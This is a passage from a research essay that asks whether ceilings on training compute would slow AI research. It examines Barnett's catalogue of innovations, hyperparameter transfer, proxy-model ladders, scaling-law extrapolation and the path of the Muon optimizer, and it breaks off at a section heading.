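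The entry that used the most compute, *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction* (Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues, 2024), took about 500,000 GPU-hours for all its models together (a GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour). Training its 7-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens took about 4.2×10^22 FLOP, a ninth of Barnett's total for the paper. Models of the same size trained on 200 billion tokens took 8.4×10^21 FLOP each. Of these, the model trained to predict four tokens at once solved 33.8% of a set of programming problems on the first attempt, compared with 30.0% for ordinary training.

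Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, studied how to divide a fixed compute budget between a larger model and more data. Under the dominant scaling law of the time, developers given ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much data. They trained over 400 models and estimated the best division in three ways. In one, they fixed nine budgets between 6×10^18 and 3×10^21 FLOP and varied the model's size within each. This method alone was enough to show their finding that model size and data should grow in roughly equal proportions.

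The fourth case is a design in which each token passes through only a few specialised parts of the model, called experts. In *DeepSeekMoE*, Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024) proposed using many small experts instead of a few large ones. They tried this first with 2 billion parameters, then with 16 billion, and finally in a preliminary test with 145 billion.

| Paper | Barnett's total (FLOP) | One run in a smaller comparison | A large run in the same paper |
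|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | 1.08×10^23 | 4.2×10^21 to 7.8×10^21 | 4.2×10^22 |
| Gloeckle and colleagues | 3.85×10^23 | 8.4×10^21 | 4.2×10^22 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.05×10^23 | at most 3×10^21 | 5.8×10^23 |
| Dai and colleagues | 1.19×10^23 | at most 1.2×10^21 | about 3.4×10^22 |

By Barnett's totals, all four innovations exceed a ceiling of 10^23. If a ceiling of 10^22 applied to single runs instead, all four teams could have found evidence for their main ideas, but none could have carried out its largest test. With a ceiling of 10^23 on single runs, at least three of the four innovations would have been legal (leaving out Hoffmann and colleagues' final validation), which raises the number allowed at that level from 29 to at least 32. The remaining high-compute entries probably include more cases where the total exceeds a ceiling but no single run does. One of them,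 an adjustment that lets models handle longer texts, exceeds 10^22 by 1%, and it would be surprising if a single run had used the whole total.

### What the totals leave out

Barnett must have left the largest run in the table out of his catalogue. After fitting their scaling law, Hoffmann and colleagues tested it by training Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, with the same amount of compute as an earlier model four times its size. That run alone took five times as much compute as Barnett counts for the whole paper. Barnett acknowledges the general problem. He estimated the compute of the paper that introduced each idea, but the proof that an idea still works at scale often comes later, from other people, and takes far more compute. Some ideas also show no benefit in a small test, so the larger test is essential. Adding the Chinchilla run would bring the total to about 6.8×10^23, which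 is still below 10^24.

Papers also leave out most failed experiments. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues, 2026) draws on the logs of 3,534 training runs behind Moshi, a speech model that the French laboratory Kyutai developed over nine months. Training the final models took less than 4% of the compute. The ablations and safety analyses that Kyutai published took 11%, debugging and failed runs almost 14%, and design and tuning the remaining 71%. An outsider who counted only the final training and the published ablations and safety analyses would therefore have underestimated the total by a factor of roughly seven.

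A ratio of seven between total compute and the final training run is probably too high for many entries in the catalogue. López-Rauhut and colleagues found a ratio of about 6.5 for Moshi's fairly standard text model, but about 40 for the novel speech model built on it. Researchers who measure something with established tools need less extra compute. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that failed runs, calibration and pilots took only about 1,000 of the original study's 48,000 GPU-hours.

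Barnett's totals also err in the other direction, overstating the compute needed, because they measure what researchers used when they had plenty. Researchers with less would economise, perhaps by testing ideas on smaller models, stopping unpromising runs early, or doing without some of the evidence. For example, Hoffmann and colleagues' three methods gave nearly the same answer, so a team short of compute could have used one. Barnett adds that scarcity might push researchers towards innovations that take less compute to find and are more useful for small models.

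The table gives the number of entries, out of 36, that would stay under a ceiling on the total compute of a project.

| Ceiling (FLOP) | Barnett's estimates | If half the compute had been enough | If the real totals were seven times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 18 | 21 | 15 |
| 10^22 | 24 | 25 | 19 |
| 10^23 | 29 | 35 | 25 |
| 10^24 | 36 | 36 | 33 |

Barnett expects that even doubling the effective cap would make a relatively small difference. This holds at 10^22, where doubling adds one entry, but not at 10^23. Six innovations lie between 1×10^23 and 2×10^23, so modest reductions in compute would have brought nearly the whole catalogue under that cap. Even with the sevenfold correction for failed experiments, more than half of the catalogue stays below 10^22. That correction matters only if the ceiling applies to whole projects. If it applies to single runs, each failed experiment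 is judged separately.

There is no comparable correction for the absence of closed laboratories from the catalogue. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic publish little about their training methods, and they experiment with more compute than almost anyone else. No public data shows whether their unpublished innovations needed much larger experiments than those in the catalogue, or whether the companies ran large experiments because they could and would have found much the same things with smaller ones.

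Counting entries also gives a minor refinement the same weight as the transformer. Barnett suggests estimating how much each innovation contributed. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents partly extrapolated evidence that two changes could account for most algorithmic progress between 2017 and 2023: the switch to transformers and the new division of compute between model size and data that Hoffmann and colleagues found. If so, a ceiling on single runs looks weaker than the count implies, because the transformer came from runs far below 10^22 and the sweep that led to the second change included no fixed-budget run above 3×10^21.

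### The rising cost of new methods

The catalogue suggests that low ceilings would have stopped few past advances, but it covers a decade in which experiments grew quickly. Barnett finds that compute per innovation rose 2.5-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4), excluding innovations that used negligible FLOP. Hardware capacity rose 2.1-fold a year, while computing power per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold, so laboratories were also spending more. If these trends continue to 2028, the median innovation that uses substantial compute will take 10^24 FLOP and a cluster of about 1,000 H100s.

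According to the same trend, the median passed 10^22 FLOP around the beginning of 2023 and 10^23 around the middle of 2025. The individual innovations show a sharper break. Of the 28 from before 2024, 23 took less than 10^22 FLOP. Of the eight from 2024, only one did, and only three took less than 10^23. A project-wide ceiling of 10^22 FLOP would have allowed most of the methods that made Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 possible, but very few of the most recent ones.

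Eight entries are a small sample, and five of them are DeepSeek's own work. Barnett warns that developers tend to cite their colleagues, so the recent part of the catalogue partly reflects how one well-equipped company does research. The trend also describes how much compute people used, and innovations from teams with larger clusters used more FLOP. Compute use in ordinary research has grown more slowly. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) found that the median GPU capacity reported in papers at leading language-processing conferences rose from 91 trillion operations per second in 2020 to 1,248 trillion in 2025. That is growth of about 1.7-fold a year, and the 2025 median is still little more than the capacity of one H100. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) found from publications and a survey that most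 research projects on large general-purpose models used one to eight GPUs in 2022 to 2024.

Barnett's catalogue ends in December 2024 and leaves out post-training, which he thought might need smaller experiments. Nobody seems to have published a similar catalogue for the methods of 2025 and 2026, but several papers disclose their compute, usually in GPU-hours. The conversion to FLOP depends on the chip and how fully it is used. *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on a language model trained mostly on Nvidia's older A100 chips, equates 250,000 GPU-hours with 5.7×10^22 FLOP, which works out to about a fifth of the chips' peak speed. Peng and colleagues measured about 45% of peak when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on H100s with 16-bit numbers.

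*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) studies post-training by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a good score. A single run in the study took 100,000 GPU-hours, which at those two rates is between 2×10^22 and 1.6×10^23 FLOP. The whole study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, or between 9×10^22 and 6×10^23 FLOP, which puts it among the largest entries in Barnett's catalogue or above all of them. Post-training experiments evidently now take a lot of compute.

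Other recent studies have large totals made up of small runs. *Predictable Scale* (2025), by researchers at the Chinese company StepFun and elsewhere, trained 3,700 language models to find out how the best learning rate changes with a model's size and data. The runs took nearly a million GPU-hours on H800s, the export version of the H100. At the speed Peng and colleagues measured, that is about 1.6×10^24 FLOP, four times Barnett's largest entry, but the average run used only about 4×10^20. At the same speed, the 2026 study of agentic reinforcement learning (training models to carry out tasks in many steps) used about 10^23 FLOP in total. Its main sweep consisted of 324 runs of around 100 GPU-hours each, or 1.6×10^20 FLOP per run. A 14-billion-parameter model, trained to check the study's predictions at a larger scale, used at most 8×10^21.

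The compute used to test new optimizers has grown the most. All the runs in the 2017 paper on AdamW, the standard optimizer for language models, took 1.8×10^19 FLOP, according to Barnett's catalogue. *MuonAll* (2025) describes adapting a newer optimizer, Muon, to large language models and training a model with 16 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active for each token, on 5.7 trillion tokens. That single run took about 10^23 FLOP, more than 5,000 times as much as all the AdamW experiments together. The comparison is a little unfair because the Muon run tested an existing optimizer at scale. A ceiling of 10^22 FLOP on single runs would have come too late to prevent Muon's invention, but it would have blocked this confirmation that Muon works in a model of that size.

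## How do results from small experiments carry over to very large models?

Developers already avoid large experiments where they can, because a frontier training run costs too much to repeat. They try things out on small models, called proxy models, and use the results to decide how to train the large one. The three main techniques are to rescale training settings from a small model by a known rule, to rank competing methods on a series of small models, and to fit a curve to the results of small runs and extend it to larger ones. The better these techniques work, the less a compute ceiling on individual experiments would limit AI research.

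All three techniques evaluate a model by its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token of a text.

### Hyperparameter transfer

The best learning rate for a model usually depends on its width, the number of values each layer passes to the next, so a rate tuned on a small model may not suit a large one. In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) trained a simple image classifier at widths from 256 to 8,192 and found that the best learning rate changed by roughly a factor of ten. When they used the narrowest model's best rate on the widest one, training went very badly or broke down.

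A simple example of the problem is a network with one input, one output and n units in between. U is the list of n connections from the input to the units, and V is the list of n connections from the units to the output. For an input x, the output is (V·U)x, where V·U is the sum of the products of matching entries in V and U. By default, the entries of U start with a typical size of 1 and those of V with a typical size of 1/√n, so the output before training has a moderate size however large n is.

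One training step at a learning rate of 1 changes V to V + θU and U to U + θV, where θ is a number that depends on the error. Multiplying this out gives the new output:

(V·U + θ U·U + θ V·V + θ² U·V) x

The term U·U is a sum of n squares that average 1, so it is about n, while V·V is only about 1. A single step therefore moves the output by about θn, which is 32 times as far at width 8,192 as at width 256. Dividing the learning rate by n reduces the large term to about θ, but it also shrinks the V·V term to about θ/n, so the input connections of a wide model hardly learn.

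Yang and colleagues solve this with the maximal update parametrization, or muP, which rescales each layer separately. In the example, muP starts V at a typical size of 1/n, divides V's learning rate by n, and multiplies U's learning rate by n. The U·U term becomes θ × n/n, and the V·V term becomes θ × n × 1/n, so both equal θ. Both sets of connections now learn at the same speed at every width, so a learning rate that suits a narrow network also suits a wide one.

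The recipe for a language model is short. Suppose a team uses the Adam optimizer, the predecessor of AdamW, and increases the width sixteenfold, from 256 to 4,096:

- The hidden layers get a learning rate 16 times lower.
- The input layer keeps its learning rate.
- The output layer gets a learning rate 16 times lower, and the variance of its starting values falls by a factor of 256 instead of the usual 16.
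- Attention, the mechanism that decides how strongly each token draws on earlier ones, needs its scores divided by the length of the vectors it compares instead of by the square root of that length.

The best-known test of muP used the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Yang and colleagues shrank its width from 4,096 to 256, which left a proxy of about 40 million parameters, and tried random combinations of settings on the proxy. They then trained the large model once with the best combination. The search used 7% as much compute as the large run. If the large run used 300 billion tokens, as the original GPT-3 did, it took about 1.2×10^22 FLOP and the search took less than 10^21. A ceiling of 10^22 FLOP would have allowed the search but not the large run.

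The new model beat the published version of the same size on most tests and was comparable to the published version with 13 billion parameters. Yang and colleagues report two flaws in this comparison. They trained their model with 32-bit numbers because it kept diverging with 16-bit numbers, which the original used. They also retrained the original as a baseline but mistakenly gave it a different kind of attention from the new model's. Their smaller tests are better controlled. For a translation model, they compared tuning the full model directly with tuning a proxy a quarter as wide. Each method got the same total compute, enough for 5 trials on the full model or 64 on the proxy. The proxy search gave better and more reliable results. Copying the proxy's settings to the full model without muP made training diverge.

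It is a little surprising that the best settings for a small model can also suit a large one. The two must behave differently, or there would be no reason to train the large one, so the best settings must stop changing at a much smaller width than the model's abilities do. Yang and colleagues call this an unsolved theoretical puzzle. They also list settings that should not transfer, mainly those that prevent a model from memorising its training data, because their best values depend on how much data there is.

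### Depth, batch size and duration

The 2022 theory covered only width, but developers also make models deeper and train them for longer. *u-μP* (2024), a refinement of muP, found that the best learning rate stayed constant across width, changed a little with the number of training steps and changed most with depth. It recommended proxy models that differ from the target model mainly in width.

Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, extended transfer to depth with a method called CompleteP. Each block of a language model adds its output to a running total, so a deeper model adds up more contributions. CompleteP divides each contribution by the model's depth relative to the proxy's and adjusts several other settings to match. Dey and colleagues transferred learning rates from 2 layers to 128, more layers than the largest Llama 3 model has. Some of the inventors of muP had argued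 that true transfer across depth was impossible. In models with 1.9 billion parameters, CompleteP reached the same loss as muP with 12% less compute for a model of ordinary shape and 34% less for a very deep one.

In the Apple study *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch & Duration* (2025), Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues added rules for batch size (the amount of data a model processes before each update) and training length. With everything else fixed, the best learning rate fell roughly with the square root of the number of steps, so a run a hundred times longer needs a rate about ten times lower. They also disagree with Dey and colleagues about depth. In the Apple experiments, dividing each contribution by the square root of the depth worked about as well as dividing it by the depth.

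The Apple team then gave each type of layer its own settings, which would take too much compute to tune directly on a large model. They searched on a model of 50 million parameters trained on 1.6 billion tokens, about 5×10^17 FLOP per run, and used the result on a model of 1.3 billion parameters that took about 420 times as much compute. With the best shared settings, the small model needed 2.3 times as much training to match the separate ones, and the large model needed 1.32 times as much. The separate settings still helped on the large model, but most of the benefit was gone, and the team could not tell whether their rules for transferring them were imperfect or the benefit shrinks with size.

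Each new optimizer needs its own version of these rules. By late 2025 researchers had worked them out for several, and *Learning Rate Transfer and Feature Learning Across Depth for Constrained Spectral Optimizers* (2026) added depth transfer for the Scion optimizer. Deriving the rules takes a few pages of algebra and checking them takes some small runs, so a compute ceiling would hardly affect this work.

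### Ladders of proxy models

Transfer gives a team good settings for a method it has already chosen. To choose between methods, researchers train each candidate at several sizes, say 10^19, 10^20 and 10^21 FLOP, and plot loss against compute. If one candidate's curve lies below another's at every size and the gap is steady or widening, they drop the one with the higher loss. The horizontal distance between the curves shows how much compute the better method saves. Researchers can compare data mixtures, network designs and optimizers this way.

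*Kimi K2* (Bai, Bao and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese AI company Moonshot, gives an unusually clear example of small experiments guiding the design of a very large model. The model has a trillion parameters, of which about 32 billion are active for each token. To decide how many experts to give it, Moonshot trained small models at roughly 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP, keeping eight experts active and varying the total. More experts always lowered the loss. Moonshot chose 384 experts, which needed 1.69 times less compute to reach a loss of 1.5 than 64 experts did, and 1.15 times less than 256, the number in DeepSeek-V3.

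Moonshot chose the number of attention heads (parallel copies of the attention mechanism) in the same way, with runs between 1.2×10^20 and 9×10^20 FLOP. Doubling the heads reduced the loss by only 0.5% to 1.2% and raised the compute needed to run the finished model on very long texts by 83%, so Moonshot kept the smaller number. Training Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens took about 3×10^24 FLOP. The runs behind both decisions were therefore more than a thousand times smaller than Kimi K2's training run, and all of them would fit under a ceiling of 10^21 FLOP.

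It is harder to establish how well rankings agree across model sizes. DataComp-LM, a 2024 benchmark for choosing pre-training data, compared data sets on models of about 400 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. Correlations between the small models' scores and the largest models' scores were above 0.8. But the largest runs took only about 6×10^21 FLOP, so this is evidence about the lower part of the compute range.

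The evidence on optimizers is more mixed. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviews conflicting measurements of the Muon optimizer. One group found that it trained models about twice as efficiently as AdamW at every size from 400 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Another found a gain of at most 1.4 times, which fell to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. Qiu and colleagues suspected that badly scaled hyperparameters explained the discrepancy. When they used the right rules to adjust hyperparameters for model size, they measured a gain of about 1.4 times at every size from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, but with the wrong rules the gain vanished quickly as the models grew.

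A scaling ladder, which tests a method on progressively larger models, can overstate or understate the method's benefit if the hyperparameters are wrong for the larger models. Hyperparameter transfer is therefore part of what makes a ladder trustworthy. In the optimizer studies, the ranking of the candidates mostly held as scale increased, but the size of the gain was much less stable. For some methods, even the ranking reverses with scale.

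There is no good public evidence on whether results from small experiments hold at the largest training scales. To check whether 384 experts beat 256 at 3×10^24 FLOP, Moonshot would have had to train a second trillion-parameter model, and companies don't do that to test a design choice they have already made. Successful large models show that the small tests did not badly mislead their developers, but not whether a rejected design would have done better.

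### Extrapolating a scaling law

The simplest scaling law is a power law:

L = a × C^(−b)

L is the loss, C is the training compute, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to their measurements. The formula is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales, and b sets its slope. For language models, b is small. In *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2025) fitted values of 0.054 for AdamW and 0.052 for Muon.

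Suppose a team trains one model with 10^19 FLOP and gets a loss of 3.00, and another with 10^21 FLOP and gets 2.38. If loss is proportional to compute^(−b), these two results are enough to estimate b. The loss fell by a factor of 1.26 over two orders of magnitude, so b is 0.05. At 10^26 FLOP, five orders of magnitude above the larger run, the formula predicts a loss of 2.38 × 10^(−0.25), or 1.34.

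If the true slope is 0.045, the loss at 10^26 will be 1.42, about 6% higher than predicted. In general, an error of δ in the slope, carried over k orders of magnitude, multiplies the predicted loss by 10^(δk).

| Error in the slope | Two orders of magnitude | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.5% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| 0.005 | 2.3% | 3.5% | 5.9% |
| 0.01 | 4.7% | 7.2% | 12.2% |

The slope is so shallow that small differences in loss correspond to large differences in compute. At a slope of 0.05, a developer would need about three times as much compute to make up a 6% difference in loss, equivalent to roughly a year of algorithmic progress at the usual estimate. Qiu and colleagues make the same point about comparisons between methods, where a 2% change in loss can change the estimated compute by 40%.

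An error of 0.005 is also easy to make. If the team had picked a poor learning rate for the larger of its two runs and measured 2.44 instead of 2.38, the fitted slope would have been 0.045. The prediction at 10^26 would then be 1.45, because both the starting point and the slope would be wrong.

The choice of formula matters even more. Text is partly unpredictable, so no model can reduce its loss to zero, and many researchers add a constant for the loss that cannot be removed. *Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (2026), for example, fits a constant plus a power law to runs with different amounts of data. With the same two measurements, 3.00 and 2.38, and an assumed constant of 1, the fitted curve gives a loss of 1.55 at 10^26 FLOP, 16% above the 1.34 of the simple law. A third run at 10^20 FLOP would hardly help the team choose between the formulas, because they predict 2.66 and 2.67 there.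 The usual remedy is a larger run, which a ceiling forbids.

Extrapolation from small models can work. The best-known public demonstration is in OpenAI's 2023 *GPT-4 Technical Report*, which describes predicting GPT-4's final loss on a private collection of computer code. OpenAI fitted a power law with a constant to the losses of models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and GPT-4's loss fell on the curve. OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's score on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2×10^25 FLOP, so the runs behind the loss prediction used at most about 2×10^21 each, and a ceiling of 10^22 would have permitted all of them.

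The GPT-4 Technical Report is weaker evidence about new ideas. OpenAI trained the small models with the same methods as GPT-4, so it was predicting only the effect of size. Outsiders cannot check its published graph in detail because the graph omits absolute compute figures. OpenAI also said that some abilities remained hard to predict, such as one task on which models had got worse with scale until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

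Using the formula to compare two methods is more demanding, because small errors in both slopes matter. In Liu and colleagues' fits, Muon needed about 52% of AdamW's compute to reach the same loss within the range they measured, but its fitted slope is shallower by 0.002. Extended by five orders of magnitude, the two formulas imply that Muon would need 81% of AdamW's compute. Rounding alone could account for half of the 0.002 difference, and the small runs can't show whether Muon's advantage would last.

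Reinforcement learning needs a different curve because a model's score on a set of tasks cannot exceed 100% and often levels off well below that. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri and colleagues (2025) fitted an S-shaped curve with three adjustable numbers: the level at which the score flattens out, the compute needed to get halfway there, and the steepness of the rise. They found that some choices, such as how to weight the training examples, mostly change how fast a model approaches its final level, while others change the level itself.

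They tested the curve on an 8-billion-parameter model by fitting it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and predicting the next 50,000. For a larger mixture-of-experts model, they fitted the first 16,000 GPU-hours and predicted up to 45,000. Both predictions were close, but they extrapolated by factors of only about two and three, compared with ten thousand for GPT-4's loss. Caution is warranted because the early part of an S-shaped curve is weak evidence of where it will flatten. Since 50,000 GPU-hours is at least about 10^22 FLOP, a ceiling of 10^22 on single runs would have stopped the test before the fitting was finished. Such a ceiling would probably restrict research on reinforcement learning more than on pre-training.

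### Muon, from speed contests to a trillion parameters

Muon shows how the three techniques combine in practice. Unlike AdamW, which adjusts each parameter separately, Muon updates a whole matrix (a table of parameters) at once. The raw update is usually strong in a few directions and weak in the rest. Muon keeps the directions but makes their strengths roughly equal, using a few matrix multiplications that take little extra time.

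Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced Muon in 2024 through contests to train a small model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. In an image-recognition contest, Muon cut the record from 3.3 seconds to 2.6 on a single Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform fewer than 10^15 operations in 2.6 seconds. In a contest to train a small language model on eight H100s, it made training about 1.35 times faster, in runs of well under an hour. Jordan's group also used Muon to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters to the level of GPT-2 in 10 hours on eight H100s, compared with 13.3 hours for AdamW. The 10-hour run used at most 3×10^20 FLOP.

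It was an open question whether Muon would work in much larger models. When Liu and colleagues at Moonshot scaled it up, its advantage shrank, which they traced to two problems. The first was that the parameters and the layers' outputs kept growing, to sizes that the number format represents less precisely. The fix was weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. They tested it by training an 800-million-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, a run of about 5×10^20 FLOP. Plain Muon's loss fell faster at first, but Muon with weight decay finished with a lower loss than plain Muon or AdamW.

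The second problem was the size of the updates. For a matrix whose longer side is m, Muon changes each entry by about 1/√m, so large matrices learn too slowly and small ones too fast. Liu and colleagues multiplied each update by √m to cancel this effect, and then by 0.2 to match the typical size of AdamW's updates. This let them reuse the learning rate and weight decay already tuned for AdamW. They chose this version after tests on small models, each trained on 4 billion tokens, in which it lowered the loss from 2.81 to 2.79.

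Liu and colleagues fitted scaling laws to models with 399 million to 1.5 billion parameters, each trained with at most about 4×10^20 FLOP. They then used Muon to train Moonlight, a 16-billion-parameter model that took about 10^23 FLOP. They also trained an otherwise identical model with AdamW up to 1.2 trillion tokens (about 2×10^22 FLOP). At that point, the Muon model solved 37.2% of a set of programming problems and the AdamW model solved 29.3%. The two were level on a test of general knowledge, and the AdamW model was ahead on one reasoning test.

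Bai and colleagues encountered a new problem while developing Kimi K2. Attention scores can grow without limit, and they did so more often with Muon than with AdamW. In a trial model with 9 billion active parameters, the largest scores soon passed 1,000, a level that usually leads to sudden jumps in the loss and sometimes to collapse. Bai and colleagues added a rule called QK-Clip. After each training step, the software finds the largest score in each attention head and, if it exceeds 100, shrinks the parameters that produce it. A score of 400, for example, is four times the limit, so the software halves both of the matrices that produce it. With this change, Kimi K2 trained on all 15.5 trillion tokens without any sudden jumps in the loss.

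*MeqMuon* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4 uses Muon with a multiplier of 0.18, close to Moonshot's 0.2. Qiu and colleagues argue that matching AdamW's step size is the wrong way to scale Muon with width, but the rule evidently works well enough at a trillion parameters. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) tested Muon on two models with many experts, at about 5×10^22 FLOP each, and found that it matched or beat AdamW, with larger gains at large batch sizes. It also found that one component, specific to a newer kind of layer, trained better with AdamW.

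Muon went from image contests to a trillion-parameter model in less than two years, and most of the information came from small tests. But Muon is a favourable case. People write about it because it succeeded, and companies rarely publish the ideas that looked just as good at 10^20 FLOP and failed later.

### Muon's path under a ceiling

A ceiling of 10^22 FLOP on single experiments would have allowed most of this research. The share depends on whether companies could still train large models as products.

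| Step | Largest run (FLOP) | Ceiling alone | Ceiling inside a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed contests and follow-up, 2024 | at most 3×10^20 | legal | legal |
| Weight decay, update size and scaling laws | 5×10^20 | legal | legal |
| AdamW model trained to compare with Moonlight | 2×10^22 | illegal | illegal |
| Moonlight | 10^23 | legal as a product | illegal |
| Kimi K2 | 3×10^24 | legal as a product | illegal |

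The table assumes that the halt works like the MIRI draft, with its whitelist above 10^22 FLOP and its ban above 10^24. It omits the trial model that revealed the exploding scores because that model could fall on either side of the ceiling. Under the ceiling, a model of that size could train on about 185 billion tokens. That is probably enough to see the problem, since researchers can stop a run as soon as the scores explode.

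A ceiling alone would mainly have prevented the AdamW comparison. Moonshot could still have trained Moonlight, because it released the model, and the run would have shown whether Muon worked at that size. A company could also skip that step and use a new optimizer directly in its next flagship model. If the attention scores exploded halfway through training, its engineers could return to an earlier checkpoint, add a fix and continue. Such failures would waste compute and make companies more cautious about unproven methods, but would not stop them from learning. For methods like Muon, a ceiling of 10^22 without a halt would probably slow progress only slightly.

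During a halt, researchers could still invent the optimizer, fix the first two problems and estimate the gain, but nobody could run the final test to confirm it. The uncertainty would grow as they added more untested methods. Suppose they find ten improvements that each appear to cut the required compute by a factor of 1.2. If all ten hold at full scale and combine well, they cut it by a factor of about six. If each is actually a factor of 1.1, the combined factor is 2.6. The ceiling would leave people unsure which figure is right, though either would be a large gain for whoever trained the next big model.

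Researchers also learn from large runs which small tests to trust. Yang and colleagues needed a 6.7-billion-parameter run to show that muP worked at that size, and OpenAI needed GPT-4 to show that its extrapolation from smaller runs worked. During a long halt, researchers could still rely on what they had learned about today's transformers, but they could not check their methods on large models of a new kind. This is probably the strongest reason to expect a ceiling to constrain research more as a halt goes on.

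Researchers still disagree about how far extrapolation can replace scale. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports researcher Tom Davidson's argument that people can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress has not slowed even though few organisations can afford frontier-sized runs. Josephson replies that the meaning of "small" has changed. At leading companies, it can mean dozens or hundreds of H100s, enough to reveal things that an independent researcher's experiments would miss. Both could be right under a ceiling of 10^22 FLOP, which a hundred H100s would reach in about a day at full speed. The disagreement matters more for a ceiling of 10^20, which would rule out most of Moonshot's small runs.

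Lowering the ceiling from 10^21 to 10^19 FLOP would have a fairly small effect on scaling-law predictions. Extrapolating to 10^26 FLOP would then span seven orders of magnitude instead of five, so an error of 0.005 in the slope would shift the predicted loss by 8% instead of 6%. But the slope would be harder to measure, and problems like the exploding attention scores might not appear at all in such small models.

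In a halt, the extrapolation that matters may also be much shorter than five orders of magnitude. A covert project would probably aim for a run it could hide, perhaps around 10^24 FLOP, which is only two orders of magnitude above a ceiling of 10^22. Over that range, an error of 0.005 in the slope would change the expected loss by about 2%, equivalent to misjudging the required compute by a factor of about 1.6.

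## Which ideas cannot be tested at small scale?

Small experiments can mislead researchers when a method's benefit changes with training compute. If an idea makes a model slightly worse at 10^20 FLOP and much better at 10^25, a laboratory under a ceiling would probably drop it. This is the best argument that a ceiling would slow AI research considerably, because the largest advances of the past decade in language modelling seem to depend on scale.

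### Two advances that grew with compute

Before the transformer, the leading language models were mostly LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read a text one token at a time and carry a running summary forward. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain an earlier estimate that better methods had cut the compute needed to train language models by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023.

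Researchers in one study started with a transformer of 3.6 million parameters and swapped its modern components for older ones, one at a time. For each swap they measured the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute the older version needed to reach the same loss. A gain of 2 means that the newer method needs half the compute. Most of the gains were small. The modern method of encoding token positions gained 44% over the original one, and newer learning-rate schedules gained less than 5%. The gains also overlapped, so four improvements whose individual gains multiply to 3.43 gave a combined gain of only 1.33.

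A second experiment compared whole designs across a range of sizes, using transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of similar size. The learning rate was tuned separately for each design, and a power law plus a constant was fitted to the losses. The slope was 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for a transformer with the older components, and 0.067 for the LSTM, so changing the components hardly affected the slope compared with switching from LSTM to transformer. At around 10^15 FLOP, the modern transformer needed six to eight times less compute than the LSTM. Extrapolating the fits to 1.3×10^22 FLOP gives a 352-fold compute saving over the LSTM for even the older transformer.

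The other scale-dependent change is the Chinchilla rule, with which Hoffmann and colleagues rebalanced model size and data. It replaced a 2020 rule by Kaplan and colleagues. The table shows what the formulas that Gundlach's team gives for the two rules imply.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Model size under the 2020 rule | Model size under the Chinchilla rule | Gain from switching |
|---|---|---|---|
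| 10^19 | 270 million | 230 million | 1.0 |
| 10^20 | 1.4 billion | 650 million | 1.2 |
| 10^21 | 7.7 billion | 1.8 billion | 1.8 |
| 10^22 | 41 billion | 5.2 billion | 3.4 |
| 10^23 | 220 billion | 15 billion | 7.3 |

The two rules lead to nearly the same model at 10^19 FLOP, so a direct comparison at that scale would show no difference, but the older rule wastes most of the compute at 10^23 FLOP.

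Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated all their results to 2×10^23 FLOP, which they treat as the compute frontier of 2025, although the largest runs that year were far larger. With that much compute, the two changes account for 91% of the total gain, measured logarithmically. They conclude that limits on compute would make such methods harder to discover as well as to use. They also raise the possibility that some methods hurt small models but would help large ones.

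The 91% depends on extrapolating by about six orders of magnitude. If the gap between the LSTM's slope and the transformer's is 25% smaller or larger than Gundlach and colleagues measured, their estimate of the total gain by 2023 falls from 3,360 to about 500 or rises to about 36,000. The two changes account for most of the gain in either case. Tuning is a more serious concern, because researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers and much less time on LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues admit that better settings might improve the LSTM's slope.

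Counting mixture-of-experts designs, like those of DeepSeek and Moonshot, as a constant gain of 2 may understate the role of scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, a 2026 essay from a research nonprofit, cites two studies, one that found a gain of 7 at 10^22 FLOP and another that found a gain of 20 at 10^20. The studies disagree widely, but in both the gain grows with compute.

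### Small tests that gave the wrong impression

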